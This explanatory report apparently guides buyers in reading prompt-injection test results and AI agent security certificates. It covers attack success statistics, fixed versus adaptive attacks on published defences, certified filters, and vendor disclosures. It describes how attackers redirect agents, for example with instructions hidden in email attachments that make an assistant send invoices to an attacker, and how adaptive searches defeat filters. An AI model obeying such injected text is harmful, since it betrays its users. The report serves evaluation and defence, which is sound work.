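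The formula also shows why two percentages with different values of k cannot be compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one jailbreak succeeded 89 per cent of the time and another only 31 per cent. The first method got 392 tries at each harmful request and the second got one. A method that works on 1 per cent of independent tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests.

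Measured results usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares measured and predicted results for several tests. The first row comes from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Success in one attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula's prediction | Measured success within k |
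|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

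In CAISI's test, 25 attempts achieved about as much as two independent ones, which would have given 82 per cent.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The shortfall arises mainly because the average combines easy and hard cases. If an agent has 100 tasks, and an attack always works on 5 of them and never on the other 95, the success rate is 5 per cent after one attempt and still 5 per cent after 100. The formula would give over 99 per cent. It would be right if the attack instead had a 5 per cent chance of working on every task at each attempt. A buyer can't tell which kind of agent a report describes if it gives only the average for one attempt.

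The vendor of the agent with five weak tasks can find those tasks and restrict the tools they use. For the agent that occasionally fails on every task, limiting attempts would help more, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that makes the formula understate the risk, because attackers learn from failures and copy what works. In the Arena, successes against most models grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped when participants found templates that worked widely, so an early success rate of 1 per cent would have underestimated the later rate.

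The number of attempts, k, can also mean different things. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so its figure reflects the randomness in the model's behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan's tracker gives the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. A buyer who reads "within 15 attempts" should ask whether the testers sent one message 15 times or 15 different messages.

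Many developers do not publish figures of this kind. In a comparison of safety documents from the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google's documents for Gemini 3 contained no prompt injection results.

### Variants of the same attack

Dependence between attempts also limits how much a tester can learn from making many of them. Suppose a vendor advertises 2,000 failed attacks on the email assistant, and the testers produced them by writing 100 slight variations of each of 20 templates. If the assistant resists one version of a template, it will probably resist most of the others, so the later versions add little information.

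Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. For n attempts in groups of m, it is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (always the same). Here n is 2,000 and m is 100. If r is 0.1, the 2,000 attempts are worth about 183 independent ones. If r is 0.5 they are worth about 40, and if r is 1 they are worth 20.

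After 2,000 distinct attacks without a success, the true success rate for attacks from the same pool is probably below 0.15 per cent, but after only 20 it could still be about 14 per cent. The tester also cannot estimate r from a test with no successes, because all the outcomes are the same. The certificate should therefore state the number of distinct templates as well as the number of attempts.

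The Arena's organisers deleted only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so a copy with one changed character counted as new. One participant submitted all 63 versions of the simulation template. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval for tool use, from 4.68 to 4.96 per cent, is so narrow that it appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, and the real uncertainty is probably much larger.

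### The choice of denominator

A success rate also depends on which attempts the tester counts. The Arena had 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 per cent. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The same successes were 12.8 per cent of submissions.

The 2025 competition had a similar discrepancy. Its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.4 per cent, but the table that reports the 27.1 and 5.7 per cent rates gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent. That table must use a smaller count of attempts or a weighted average. Comparing the 2025 indirect rate of 27.1 per cent with the 2026 rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent can't show how much models improved, because the denominators, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed.

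Dividing by scenarios instead gives the share of the agent's tasks that someone subverted at least once. For two models in the Arena, the two measures give very different results.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Successful share of the 2,679 transferred attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

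A vendor that used Opus 4.5 could truthfully advertise that 99.5 per cent of attacks failed, while a competitor could point out that attackers succeeded in over a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack can only rise as testers make more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts per scenario.

A tester can also calculate the success rate per attacker. The 50 most active participants in the Arena, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88 per cent of the activity. Suppose that 20 people test the accountant's assistant. Nineteen beginners make 10 attempts each and fail, while one expert makes 810 attempts and steals the invoices 10 times. The success rate is 1 per cent of attempts, 5 per cent of attackers and 100 per cent of experts. If the vendor invited another 100 beginners, who each made 10 failed attempts, the rate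 per attempt would fall to 0.5 per cent without any change to the product.

Errors in judging can distort all of these figures, especially when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the measured rate as the true rate times the share of successes that the judge recognises, plus the failure rate times the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes but wrongly counts 1 per cent of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.4 per cent, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes. At the same true rate, a judge that missed half of the successes and made no other errors would report 0.25 per cent, which would make the product look better. For invoice theft, testers can avoid most of this problem by checking whether the invoices arrived at the attacker's address.

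## The study of twelve defences: fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that testers write beforehand and run unchanged against every product. In an adaptive attack, the tester sees how the product responds and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. The two methods can give very different results for the same product. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

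### How the study worked

Three of the twelve defences add or repeat instructions in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Ten of them address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly tried a text, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the most promising attempts. Depending on the defence, the attacker was a mathematical procedure with access to the model's internals, a language model trained by trial and error, a language model that rewrote earlier attempts, or a person.

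Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. An automated search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario. The table compares the search's results with those of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack for seven defences on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
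| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

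The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a specially trained model. Its developers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96 per cent. Of the four defences tested outside AgentDojo, three failed in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. Against the fourth, the attackers redirected the model to their own task with over 80 per cent accuracy.

The fixed test also could not show whether any of the filters helped GPT-5 Mini, because the fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even with no defence. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its filtered product blocked every attack, even if the model would have resisted them all without the filter.

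The comparison exaggerates the effect of adaptation in one respect. The fixed test used one standard attack, while the search counted as successful if any of up to 800 attempts worked, so some of the increase comes from the extra attempts. But in the scenarios where the search succeeded, it usually took far fewer than 800. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and model.

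The attackers also had advantages that a stranger emailing the accountant's assistant would lack. For example, they could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it. Nasr and colleagues gave them these advantages deliberately, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard that would be. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads outside text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios.

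### The human testers

More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which defences were in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

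The share of submissions that succeeded could be very low even in a scenario that someone had beaten. It was 0.4 per cent when MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning.

### What later studies found

Research in 2026 has largely confirmed the result for filters and for defences that depend on the model's own judgement. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether each attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. With PIGuard in place, the attack success rate still rose from 0 to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON.

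The success of attacks also depended heavily on the user's request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of tasks where the user specified everything the agent should do, and in 54.2 per cent of tasks where the user left the choice of action to outside text. The accountant's assistant may therefore be much safer when she asks for a summary than when she tells it to do whatever her messages require. Testers should report which kinds of request they used.

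Fixed rules outside the model have held up better. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls, and ROPE tracks where data came from. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks against these two defences succeeded in at most 11 per cent of any group of tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary software checked each answer before the user saw it.

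The evidence for such rules is still limited. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warned that developers have tested them mainly on fixed attacks, as they once did with filters. In their test, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6 per cent. But they used a small model and a single handwritten attack template, and said the result does not establish that such defences are harder to beat. Rules can also make an agent less useful. With DRIFT, which combines rules with a language model's judgement, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2 per cent without it.

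Newer models are also harder to attack automatically. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts, and in 30 per cent of cases within four attempts. Attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, in line with the Arena's results.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks replayed from Gray Swan's Arena now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then had a group of AI agents share notes while searching for attacks, and these agents still got past the most robust models tested. The team switched off the filters around Gemini and used mostly harmless goals, such as calling a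 tool unrelated to the user's request, so the results do not show how often an attacker could steal invoices from a finished product. Every model's resistance fell considerably when the attacking agents used a more capable model, so the result of an adaptive test may become out of date even if the product never changes.

### What a pass on a fixed set means

A product that passes a fixed test has resisted the attacks in that test. Its resistance to other attacks depends on how similar they are to the ones tested and on whether the vendor prepared for the test. *PIArena* (2026) compared defences on a common platform and found that those that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

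A vendor that knows the test set can tune its product to it without being dishonest. Suppose the maker of the email assistant trains its filter on a public collection of well-known attacks, and the certifying body tests with the same collection. The filter may learn to recognise features of those texts that a new attack wouldn't have. Engineers can also overfit gradually, by trying ten versions of the filter and keeping the one that scores best.

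A scheme can detect some of this by keeping part of the set secret. It might publish 500 attacks and hold back another 500 of the same kinds. If 2 of the published attacks succeed (0.4 per cent) but 30 of the secret ones do (6 per cent), the gap suggests that the vendor has fitted the product to the published half. The scheme would have to replace any secret attacks it shows the vendor, because the vendor could then fit the product to those too.

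### Test conditions that a report should state

A buyer needs five pieces of information to interpret an attack success rate:

- Whether the testers adapted their attacks to this product. Attacks that someone adapted to another product and then replayed are a fixed set for this one.
- What the testers knew and could see. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is clear about this: both kinds of attacker know the website and the user's task, but only the adaptive attacker gets feedback from the defended agent.
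- How much time and how many queries the testers had for each goal, and how skilled they were. For automated tests, the report should name the attacking model. Hofer and colleagues found that some models refuse to write attacks, which could make a weak product look strong.
- Which filters and other safeguards were active. If customers can switch a filter off, the report should give results with and without it.
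- Whether the scheme held the attacks back from the vendor, and whether the vendor had seen results from the same set before.

For example, a report on the email assistant could state that two experienced testers spent ten days trying to steal invoices, made at most 2,000 queries, knew the product's tools but not its system prompt, could see its replies, and attacked it with all filters on. A buyer could then judge whether a likely attacker would have more time or better information.

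A report that adaptive testers failed also needs evidence that they could have succeeded. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, is a good example. Its developers tried an automated adaptive attack, which made no progress in most configurations. They concluded that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed only that their method resists fixed attacks. Testers can check their attack by running it on the same product with its defences removed. If it fails there too, its failure against the full product is only weak evidence that the defences work.

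### Using both kinds of test

Fixed sets are still useful. Anyone can rerun them easily, and because every product faces the same attacks, buyers can compare products or successive versions of one product. A failure is also informative, because a product that falls for a well-known attack needs work whatever else it resists.

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat. Human testers are expensive and vary in skill, so two vendors' results may differ because one hired better testers. Two automated searches may also take different paths. According to Kurakin and colleagues, outsiders cannot reproduce most of the automated attackers that researchers have described, because their developers withhold the code or attacking model for fear of misuse. The only exception they found had very little success, even against older models. Developers who test their own defences may also miss weaknesses. Ma and colleagues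 mention a study that broke thirteen defences for image classifiers, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

A certification scheme could run a fixed set of attacks, partly secret, whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the tools, and at each periodic retest, such as AIUC-1's quarterly ones. A drop in the score after a change would show that the change had weakened the product's resistance. Independent testers would attack the product adaptively before the first certificate, at each renewal and after any major change, with the same budget for every vendor. The scheme would add their successful attacks to the secret part of the fixed set and use them to test later versions of every product.

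The certificate should report the results of fixed and adaptive tests separately. If 1 of 1,000 fixed attacks succeeded and adaptive testers achieved 3 of their 10 goals, adding the numbers together would hide the more serious adaptive result.

### Statistical certification

Some researchers use "certified" in a mathematical sense, to mean that a product's error rate is below a limit, with a stated level of confidence. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to filters made from an ordinary language model instructed to answer "block" or "allow" for each text. The developer chooses the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, and the method looks for instructions that keep missed attacks within that limit while letting through as many harmless texts as possible.

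Under this method, the developer uses one set of examples to write the instructions and a separate set to certify them. Suppose the filter may miss at most 10 per cent of attacks, and it is tested on 1,000 that played no part in its design. It must miss clearly fewer than 100, because a filter that exceeds the limit could score just under 100 by luck. If the true miss rate were 10 per cent, the chance of 87 or fewer misses would be below a tenth. A developer who sees 87 misses can therefore claim, with 90 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below 10 per cent.

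The confidence level describes how often the procedure would wrongly approve a filter. If developers repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, a filter that exceeds the limit would pass at most 10 per cent of the time. This does not mean that an approved filter blocks 90 per cent of attacks. The calculation also accounts for repeated tries. A developer who tests 20 sets of instructions and wants the same confidence in all the approved ones can accept only about 75 misses for each, because testing more sets makes it more likely that one will do well by chance. Ordinary test reports rarely make this correction.

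The guarantee held in practice when the attacks came from the same source. Jawad and colleagues divided one dataset at random 50 times and set a limit of 20 per cent. The method certified a filter in 49 of the 50 cases, and all 49 filters stayed below the limit on new examples. However, a strict limit can lead a filter to reject many harmless texts. With a limit of 10 per cent, one filter missed only 2 per cent of attacks but rejected 42 per cent of harmless texts, so an accountant could hardly use an assistant that relied on it for ordinary messages.

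The guarantee covers the filter's average miss rate on attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the certification examples. It does not cover what the agent does with an attack that gets through. The model might ignore the attack, or a list of approved recipients might stop it. Jawad and colleagues also warn that the certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks, the users or the model behind the filter changes, and that the guarantee excludes adaptive attackers.

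To see why the mix matters, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 certification attacks hide instructions in message bodies and 100 hide them in calendar invitations. The filter misses 18 of the first group (2 per cent) and 60 of the second (60 per cent). That makes 78 misses, or 7.8 per cent, so the filter passes if the limit is 10 per cent. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send only calendar invitations, and the filter will miss 60 per cent of them. The certification calculation was correct, but it applied only to the original mix of attacks.

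Real filters can vary at least this much. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, fixed the settings of three published filters on one benchmark and tested them on five other collections of attacks. The filters missed between 1 and 97 per cent of the attacks. They gave the missed attacks a very high probability of being harmless, so no low confidence score would have warned the operator.

In a further test, Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The filter certified at the 10 per cent limit let through no more than 7 per cent of these attacks, while one they had optimised without a limit let through 80 per cent. This is encouraging, but the attacker chose variants from a prepared list and did not learn from the filter's answers.

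A vendor that advertises a statistical guarantee should therefore state the pool of attacks, the limit, the confidence level and the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks. The scheme could also recalculate the limit each quarter using attacks that adaptive testers recently found, though the new limit would apply only to attacks like those.

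## The UiPath certificate and a developer's system card: how partial disclosure misleads

Buyers usually first hear of a certificate from a press release or a badge on a website, and these can leave out nearly everything needed to interpret a test. Four certified vendors disclose very little about their results in their public statements. Some developers of language models publish much more, but their figures describe the models, not the products other companies build on them.

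### What UiPath published

UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 9 March. It named the auditor, Schellman, and three product groups: IXP, which extracts data from documents; Agents, which customers use to build their own agents; and Autopilot, an assistant. UiPath said outside evaluators had tested the products across "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" and would run further tests every quarter.

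A buyer can't tell from the product names exactly what was tested. UiPath gave no version numbers and introduced the list with the word "including", so it may be incomplete. An agent that a customer builds will also have its own instructions, tools and permissions, which the evaluators can't have tested. Customers can even bring their own model, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or their own servers. UiPath applies the same policies and logging to every model, but models differ widely in resistance, as the Arena's range of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent showed.

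In the announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani called the 2,000 scenarios "technical evaluations". A later UiPath web page, *Govern every AI agent, model, and action on one trusted control plane*, called them "adversarial scenarios" covering prompt injection, data theft, hallucination triggers and tool misuse. A hallucination trigger can be an innocent question that the model answers wrongly, so some of the scenarios may have involved no attacker. UiPath did not say how the scenarios were split. If the evaluators divided them evenly among the four categories and three product groups, each group faced about 167 prompt injection scenarios, all of which could have been direct injections.

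The same web page credits Schellman with running the scenarios. But when Schellman (2026) announced its partnership with AIUC in February, it described running the scenarios as AIUC's job and its own as collecting audit evidence and reporting. In a blog post about the certificate, Scott Roberts, UiPath's chief information security officer, also distinguished Schellman's audit from the work of "third-party evaluators and red-teamers". The web page is probably a simplification, but the difference matters to a buyer because AIUC has commercial interests in the certificate that Schellman does not share.

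None of these pages gives the version of the standard, the attack families, the number of failures or an attack success rate. UiPath's security page, *Trust by design. Governance at scale*, doesn't give them either. In April 2026 it showed the logos of several other compliance schemes but didn't mention AIUC-1. UiPath directs customers to a separate trust centre for its certificates and security reports, and a buyer should ask there for the full audit report.

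The results in that report may be very good. Zeltser regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. But UiPath wrote that the certification "validates that UiPath's AI agents operate safely and securely", and its public pages don't provide enough evidence for such a broad claim.

### Fieldguide, Cursor and BlackLine

Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to accounting firms, announced on 6 May that its Field Agents had received the certificate, again with Schellman as auditor. It wrote that certification "involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real-world incidents". Schellman had used the same sentence three months earlier to describe AIUC-1 in general, so readers cannot tell from it how many attacks Field Agents faced. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, called the testing some of the most rigorous her firm had seen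 in this field, but a product can do badly in a rigorous test. Fieldguide referred readers to its trust centre for more information.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published even less. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded an update to Cursor's security page in August. Cursor now lists AIUC-1 alongside ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and provides the certificates and reports on request. It gave the edition of each ISO standard but not the version of AIUC-1, even though AIUC-1 changes every quarter. It also attributed the certificate to the company without naming the agent that AIUC certified.

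Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported on 18 November that BlackLine, the most recent of the four, called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate. UiPath had been the first enterprise automation platform, and Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory firms. Such claims depend on how the vendor defines its category and don't indicate how well its product resists attack.

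Two of the vendors disclosed other ties to the scheme. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, and Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits. These ties are a further reason to read the report itself, though neither shows that AIUC treated the vendors leniently. Fin, which also sells an agent, likewise advises buyers to read the report and look for details including the scope, the standard's version and the evaluation results.

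### What a system card discloses

A system card is a document in which a model's developer describes the tests it ran before release. The Gray Swan benchmark results given earlier come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time. In the passage that Schneier on Security quoted, the figures for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, were 2.6 and 5.9 per cent.

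The card also reports tests of browser agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune in its own software. If the scenarios were independent, this result would be decent evidence that attacks succeed in fewer than about 2.3 per cent of scenarios of the same kind. Zero would look much better in an advertisement than the 2.0 per cent in the other test, but the two results are compatible.

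Anthropic's earlier cards contained less flattering figures. Its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings, and VentureBeat found that results differed between them by an order of magnitude. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. The rate was far higher in a browser, where professional red-teamers attacked 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat reported in February that, for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

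Anthropic chooses which tests its system cards include, and no outside body certifies the cards. Results are also hard to compare across editions. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in its coding test and Opus 4.8 did not, but this doesn't show that the later model is weaker unless both faced equally strong attackers. Even so, the cards show which settings were weakest and how much the safeguards helped, information missing from the four vendors' announcements.

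### Why a model's result does not carry over to a product

Suppose the accountant's email assistant runs on Opus 5, and its maker advertises the 2.0 per cent from Anthropic's card. That figure describes the model with the benchmark's instructions and tools. The assistant has different instructions and tools, and its software may present outside text to the model differently.

One helpful feature could change the result. Many of the accountant's suppliers send forms as attachments, so the maker might instruct the assistant to "follow the steps in attached forms". The model would then have a legitimate reason to obey text in attachments, and an attacker could add a step telling it to send invoices. The product can also be safer than the model alone, since the list of approved recipients may stop attacks that fooled the model.

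A model's name may also be less specific than it looks. A vendor could use Opus 5 for difficult requests and the cheaper Sonnet 5 for routine summaries, and still advertise the product as "built on Claude". On the figures in Anthropic's card, an attacker would be almost three times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5. Developers also sell one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the two as configurations of a single model with different safeguards. Those safeguards mainly concern dangerous uses in fields such as biology, but configuration matters for injection too, and a model's name may not identify it.

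A good result for the underlying model is mildly encouraging, since a product built on a weak model depends more on its other defences. But the buyer still needs a test of the finished product.

### A true claim of 97 per cent

Even a test of the finished product can mislead if the vendor publishes only the total. Suppose testers made 2,000 attacks on the email assistant. They typed 1,900 of them directly into the assistant, and 19 succeeded. They hid the other 100 in email attachments, and 40 succeeded. The total is 59 successes, or 2.95 per cent, and the vendor advertises that its assistant "resisted 97 per cent of prompt injection attacks".

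The claim is true but nearly useless to the accountant's employer. Only staff can type to the assistant, so an outsider has to reach it through the messages and files it reads. The relevant figure is the 40 per cent failure rate for attachments. Because that figure comes from only 100 attempts, the true rate for attachments like these is probably between 31 and 50 per cent. Even 31 per cent is more than ten times the advertised failure rate.

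The overall attack success rate is so low because 95 per cent of the attacks came through the channel that the assistant handles well. The vendor could lower the rate further without changing the product. If the testers added another 2,000 direct attacks and 20 of them succeeded, the total would be 79 successes in 4,000, and the vendor could advertise 98 per cent resistance.

Totals can even rank two products in the wrong order, as a comparison with a competing assistant shows.

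| Product | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attachment attacks that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's assistant | 19 of 1,900 (1%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 59 of 2,000 (2.95%) |
| A competing assistant | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 205 of 2,000 (10.25%) |

The competitor fails half as often in each channel, yet its overall failure rate is more than three times as high. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because the competitor's testers made half of their attacks through attachments, the harder channel to defend. A buyer who compared only the overall rates would choose the weaker product, and the vendor that commissioned the more useful test would lose the sale.

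Testers in this example could end up with such a mix by accident, because direct attacks are easy to produce in large numbers. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each attack family would solve the problem, whether or not the mix was deliberate.

### Other forms of omission

The vendor could go further and drop the attachment attacks from its report. That would leave 19 successes in 1,900 attempts, and the vendor could truthfully claim 99 per cent resistance. Buyers can often detect this omission by listing everything the product reads and checking that the report gives a result for each item. If the assistant reads attachments and the report covers only typed messages, the gap is obvious. A missing attack technique or language is harder to notice.

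Results can also look better because the tests were run after repairs. Suppose the vendor fixes the weakness, the testers repeat the same 100 attachment attacks, and none succeeds. They then write 100 new ones, and 15 succeed. The vendor could report "no successes" by citing only the repeated attacks. A buyer who saw all three results (40 in 100 before the repair, then 0 and 15) would know that the repair helped a great deal but fitted the known attacks too closely.

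This question is more pressing for AIUC-1, because AIUC may help vendors fix problems. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team works with the vendor to close gaps in its policies and technical controls, then runs the technical tests. This help benefits the vendor and may make the product safer for customers, but AIUC may then test controls that it advised the vendor to build. By contrast, the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies forbid them to advise their clients on these subjects.

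A favourable configuration is easier to overlook, because every figure in the report may be correct. For instance, the testers might attack the assistant while a setting is on that requires the accountant to approve each outgoing message. If they count only stolen invoices and the person playing the accountant always refuses, the attack success rate will be zero. Many customers will turn the setting off within a week because approving every message is tiresome. The buyer needs results for the settings it will use, or at least with and without each optional safeguard, as Anthropic gives in its system cards.

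A buyer who sees only a scenario count can learn how much work the testers did, but not how well the system resisted the attacks. A vendor could advertise "tested against 2,000 scenarios" whether 59 or 1,000 of the attacks succeeded. The missing outcomes matter particularly under AIUC-1 because the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

An old test date can be just as misleading. UiPath announced its certificate in March 2026, and at least two more rounds of quarterly tests should have taken place by November. On its later web page, UiPath promises quarterly retests but gives no date or result for any of them, and repeats the original count. Anthropic alone released new models in May, July and September. A vendor that switched to one of them after its last test would be selling a different configuration from the one in its report, and "independently tested" would be true only of the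 older one.

### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller declines to disclose, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. If a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, it will stay silent only if the truth is worse than what buyers would otherwise believe.

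Suppose five vendors sell email assistants, and attachment attacks succeed against them 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. Buyers know these five rates but not which vendor has which. If all five vendors stay silent, buyers expect the average rate, 20 per cent, from each. The vendors at 0 and 10 per cent therefore gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30 per cent, so the vendor at 20 per cent now gains by publishing too. The last two average 35 per cent, so the vendor at 30 per cent also gains by publishing. Only the worst vendor is left, and buyers can infer its rate from its silence.

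Economists call this process unravelling, and it needs several conditions that the market for agents doesn't reliably meet. One is that disclosure must be free or very cheap. If publishing costs a vendor as much as a 12-point rise in its perceived success rate, the process stops early. The vendors at 0 and 10 per cent still publish, but the vendor at 20 per cent does not, because publishing would improve buyers' estimate of its rate by only 10 points. Buyers then can't tell the three silent vendors apart and know only that their rates average 30 per cent. Robert Verrecchia analysed the effect of such costs in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

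Buyers must also know that the vendor has the information. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a seller with no news. Suppose that only half of the vendors at each success rate have tested attachments. Those that found rates of 30 or 40 per cent stay silent, along with all the vendors that ran no test. The average rate among the silent vendors is about 24 per cent, so a vendor at 40 per cent looks much better than it is. A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate has received test results, but they may not separate attachments from other channels. A buyer should therefore first ask whether the report contains a result for attachments, and then ask for the result. A vendor that answers yes to the first question can no longer claim that it has no result to share.

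A further condition is that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no report guessed that the hidden information was better than it was. Software buyers may be more careful, but many see only the badge and never learn that a fuller report exists.

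The argument also assumes that a vendor's statements are true and that buyers understand them. A claim such as "97 per cent" is harder to interpret than silence, because it seems to answer the question. A sceptical buyer would assume the worst result consistent with the claim. If the vendor discloses that 59 of 2,000 attacks succeeded and that 100 of the 2,000 used attachments, up to 59 of those 100 could have succeeded. If it does not disclose how many used attachments, the claim puts no limit on the failure rate for attachments.

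This is not enough to conclude that UiPath's results were bad. Its competitors may publish no more than it does, the audit report may be available to customers, and publishing has drawbacks. A certified vendor's failure to publish its results is therefore only weak evidence that they were bad. Refusing to show them to a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement is much stronger evidence, because the agreement removes most of the drawbacks of disclosure. The vendor may still have an innocent reason, such as a contract with the testers, but it should be able to state it.

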